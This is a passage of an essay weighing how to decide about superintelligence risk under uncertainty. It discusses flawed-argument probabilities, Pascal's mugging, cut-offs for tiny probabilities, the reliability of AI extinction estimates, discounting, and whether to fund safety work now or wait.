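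*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, said the chance of the Large Hadron Collider producing a disastrous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well support that number, but the chance that somebody has made a mistake is much larger, so the number is a poor guide to how safe we should feel.

Arguments about AI have more room for error than arguments about colliders. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For the claim that diminishing returns will prevent superintelligence, the theory might be that research follows the equation with λ and β, and the model would supply their values. If each part has a 97 percent chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, the whole argument has about a 9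 percent chance of being wrong. The 97 percent figure seems generous, because nobody has measured λ or β well.

Now take a sceptic who has an argument that superintelligence has only a 0.1 percent chance of arriving by some date. The sceptic allows a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, would put the chance at 20 percent. With these invented numbers,

P(X) = 0.1% × 0.9 + 20% × 0.1 ≈ 2.1%

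Nearly all of the 2.1 percent comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Including that possibility changes the decision, because 0.1 percent is below the first threshold of 0.25 percent for superintelligence and 2.1 percent is well above it.

The sceptic's best reply is to dispute the 20 percent, which is the probability they would have assigned without the argument. If they would have assigned 1 percent, the total is only 0.19 percent. They could also find a second argument. If it also has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, independently of the first, both fail only 1 percent of the time, and the total falls to about 0.3 percent even starting from 20 percent. Weaver and Wood did something like this in 1979, when they re-examined whether the atmosphere could catch fire. But arguments that share an assumption tend to fail together, and many arguments against superintelligence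 assume that future AI will work much like today's language models.

Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the probability. It could, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Estimates near 100 percent have more room to fall than to rise, and allowing for uncertainty makes little difference to estimates in the middle.

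### Pascal's mugging

If a possible flaw can raise a low estimate so much, anyone with a frightening story may seem able to demand money. The threshold formula makes this worse, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

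In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tells Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word. So the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly a hundred days. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

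In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. People who worry about AI can end up arguing like the stranger if they aren't careful. Suppose someone counts 10²⁴ possible future people as well as the 8 billion alive now. The probability needed to justify spending $10 billion then falls to one in a quintillion, and almost any story about the end of the world would meet it. That is a good reason to count only living people here.

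In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, so he would refuse the mugger. He thinks people who always maximise expected value will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists cut-offs that people have proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton's own cut-off is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can choose different ones within reason.

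A 0.38 percent chance, or about 1 in 260, is too high to ignore even under Buffon's cut-off, which is by far the highest of these. But it isn't obvious which probability to compare with the cut-off. At the original threshold, the catastrophe has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening, but the chance that the $10 billion programme prevents it is only about 1 in 800,000. Buffon and Condorcet would take the first probability seriously and ignore the second.

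Kosonen considers this the strongest argument from small probabilities against work on such risks. She responds with an example in which many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, but together would probably succeed. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, each operator has to consider what they can all achieve together, and on that approach the argument no longer justifies ignoring AI risk.

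Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely someone divides up the future. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic destroying humanity between one and two o'clock one afternoon in 2055 may be tiny, and so may the chance for the hour after that. If we could ignore each hour's risk, we could ignore the whole century's, which would be absurd. Philosophers have more careful versions of the rule, but these also have problems. Kosonen says one version would lead people to pay for things they could have kept for free. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that both chasing tiny probabilities and ignoring them have consequences that are hard to accept.

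### One in a million

We don't need to solve the paradox to decide about superintelligence. Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risks, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a one-in-a-million chance is already too high to raise the problem of Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes because of it, but pilots still rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before they take off. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although Lewis puts the chance of such an impact between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Kokotajlo (2018) found it hard to think of a principle for dismissing work to prevent extinction that wouldn't also rule out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

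These examples show that small probabilities can matter, but not that they justify any sacrifice. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is sensible, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice. If AI catastrophe had a one in a million chance, the original formula would justify spending only $80 million to remove 1 percent of the risk. Someone who sincerely puts the odds at one in a million can therefore reject the $10 billion programme by ordinary arithmetic, without relying on Monton's argument.

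The harder question is how anyone could know that the odds are one in a million. Engineers have records of millions of flights, and astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts. A commenter on Lewis's post suggests that such evidence is the difference between prudence and being mugged. On this view, we should take even a one in a trillion chance at face value if good evidence supports it, but be suspicious of numbers that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* examines the similar idea that we may treat low probabilities as zero when the evidence for them is poor. This seems reasonable for the mugger's magic, but it is risky for AI, because poor evidence also makes it hard to be sure that the probability is low.

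### One percent and 10 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, think the evidence for any probability of AI extinction is poor. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past cases, but AI extinction has none. Astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction at least a 12 percent chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the graph.

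A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. So a forecaster can exaggerate rare risks for an entire career without anyone being able to tell.

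They ask what difference it makes if officials believe the risk is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, since both sound low. On the first set of assumptions, it determines whether officials can ignore the risk, because the threshold of 0.0125 percent lies between the two. If an estimate of 1 percent could be a hundred times too high, an official can't rely on it to tell which side of the threshold the risk is on. An estimate of 10 percent would still be above the threshold after the same error. They say that 10 percent over a few decades would make AI risk a top priority if anyone could justify the number.

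Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to banning the release of open AI models because somebody puts the risk at 5 percent, but a weaker objection to paying for research. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if the probabilities are so uncertain, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, and that good policies should work if the risk is high too.

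*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide. Decision-makers often have only rough probabilities from experts, and doing nothing is also a choice. An official who turns down the $10 billion programme because the numbers are unreliable is acting as if p were below the threshold, or as if the programme wouldn't work.

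At 10 percent, Pascal's mugging and Monton's rule are irrelevant, and on the figures above, spending on AI does more good than spending on malaria. The unreliability of the estimate is a reason to look for better evidence, and the best remaining objection is that r may be close to zero. At 1 percent, the mugging is still irrelevant, but giving to the malaria charities does more good, and a hundredfold error would reverse the decision even if the money had no better use.

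### If it is far off

A person may accept that superintelligence will probably come and still see no reason to act now. Economists often value future losses less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss in fifty years counts slightly less than a quarter as much as the same loss today, so the threshold rises from 0.0125 percent to about 0.055 percent. Many philosophers think we shouldn't discount lives at all. Even with the discount, a fifty-year delay changes the threshold less than a tenfold change in r does.

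In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in about fifty years, nobody would call it too soon to worry, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to prepare. Some preparations take a long time. Nielsen mentions the ozone hole as a danger that people largely dealt with, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer.

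But astronomers could calculate when the asteroid would arrive and would know what they had to deflect. Superintelligence is more like an asteroid whose orbit is so uncertain that it might arrive in five years, in a hundred or never. The sensible first step would be to build better telescopes. For AI, that means measuring what systems can do and how fast they are improving, which is useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small.

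The case for waiting with the rest is that people will understand AI better later, so the same money will achieve more. Suppose that a programme today would remove a fraction r₁ of the total risk. Ten years from now, the same programme would remove a larger fraction, r₂, of whatever risk was still ahead. If a share f of the risk falls within those ten years, waiting is better when

r₂ × (1 − f) > r₁

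If only a fifth of the risk falls in the next decade, the later programme has to be 1.25 times as effective as one started now to make up for the delay. If two thirds of the risk does, it has to be three times as effective. So someone who expects superintelligence around 2090 has a good case for waiting, while someone who expects it in the early 2030s has a poor one, even if they agree about everything else.

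Waiting doesn't produce knowledge by itself, though. Somebody has to do the research that makes r₂ larger than r₁, and researchers need years of training first. The best argument for delay used to be Michael Littman's, that nobody could design airbags before there were cars. Nielsen offers some support for it, finding that work on real systems makes progress more easily than the abstract philosophy common in early writing on the subject. People who waited for real systems may therefore have lost little. Researchers now have such systems, so Littman's argument is a much weaker reason to keep waiting.
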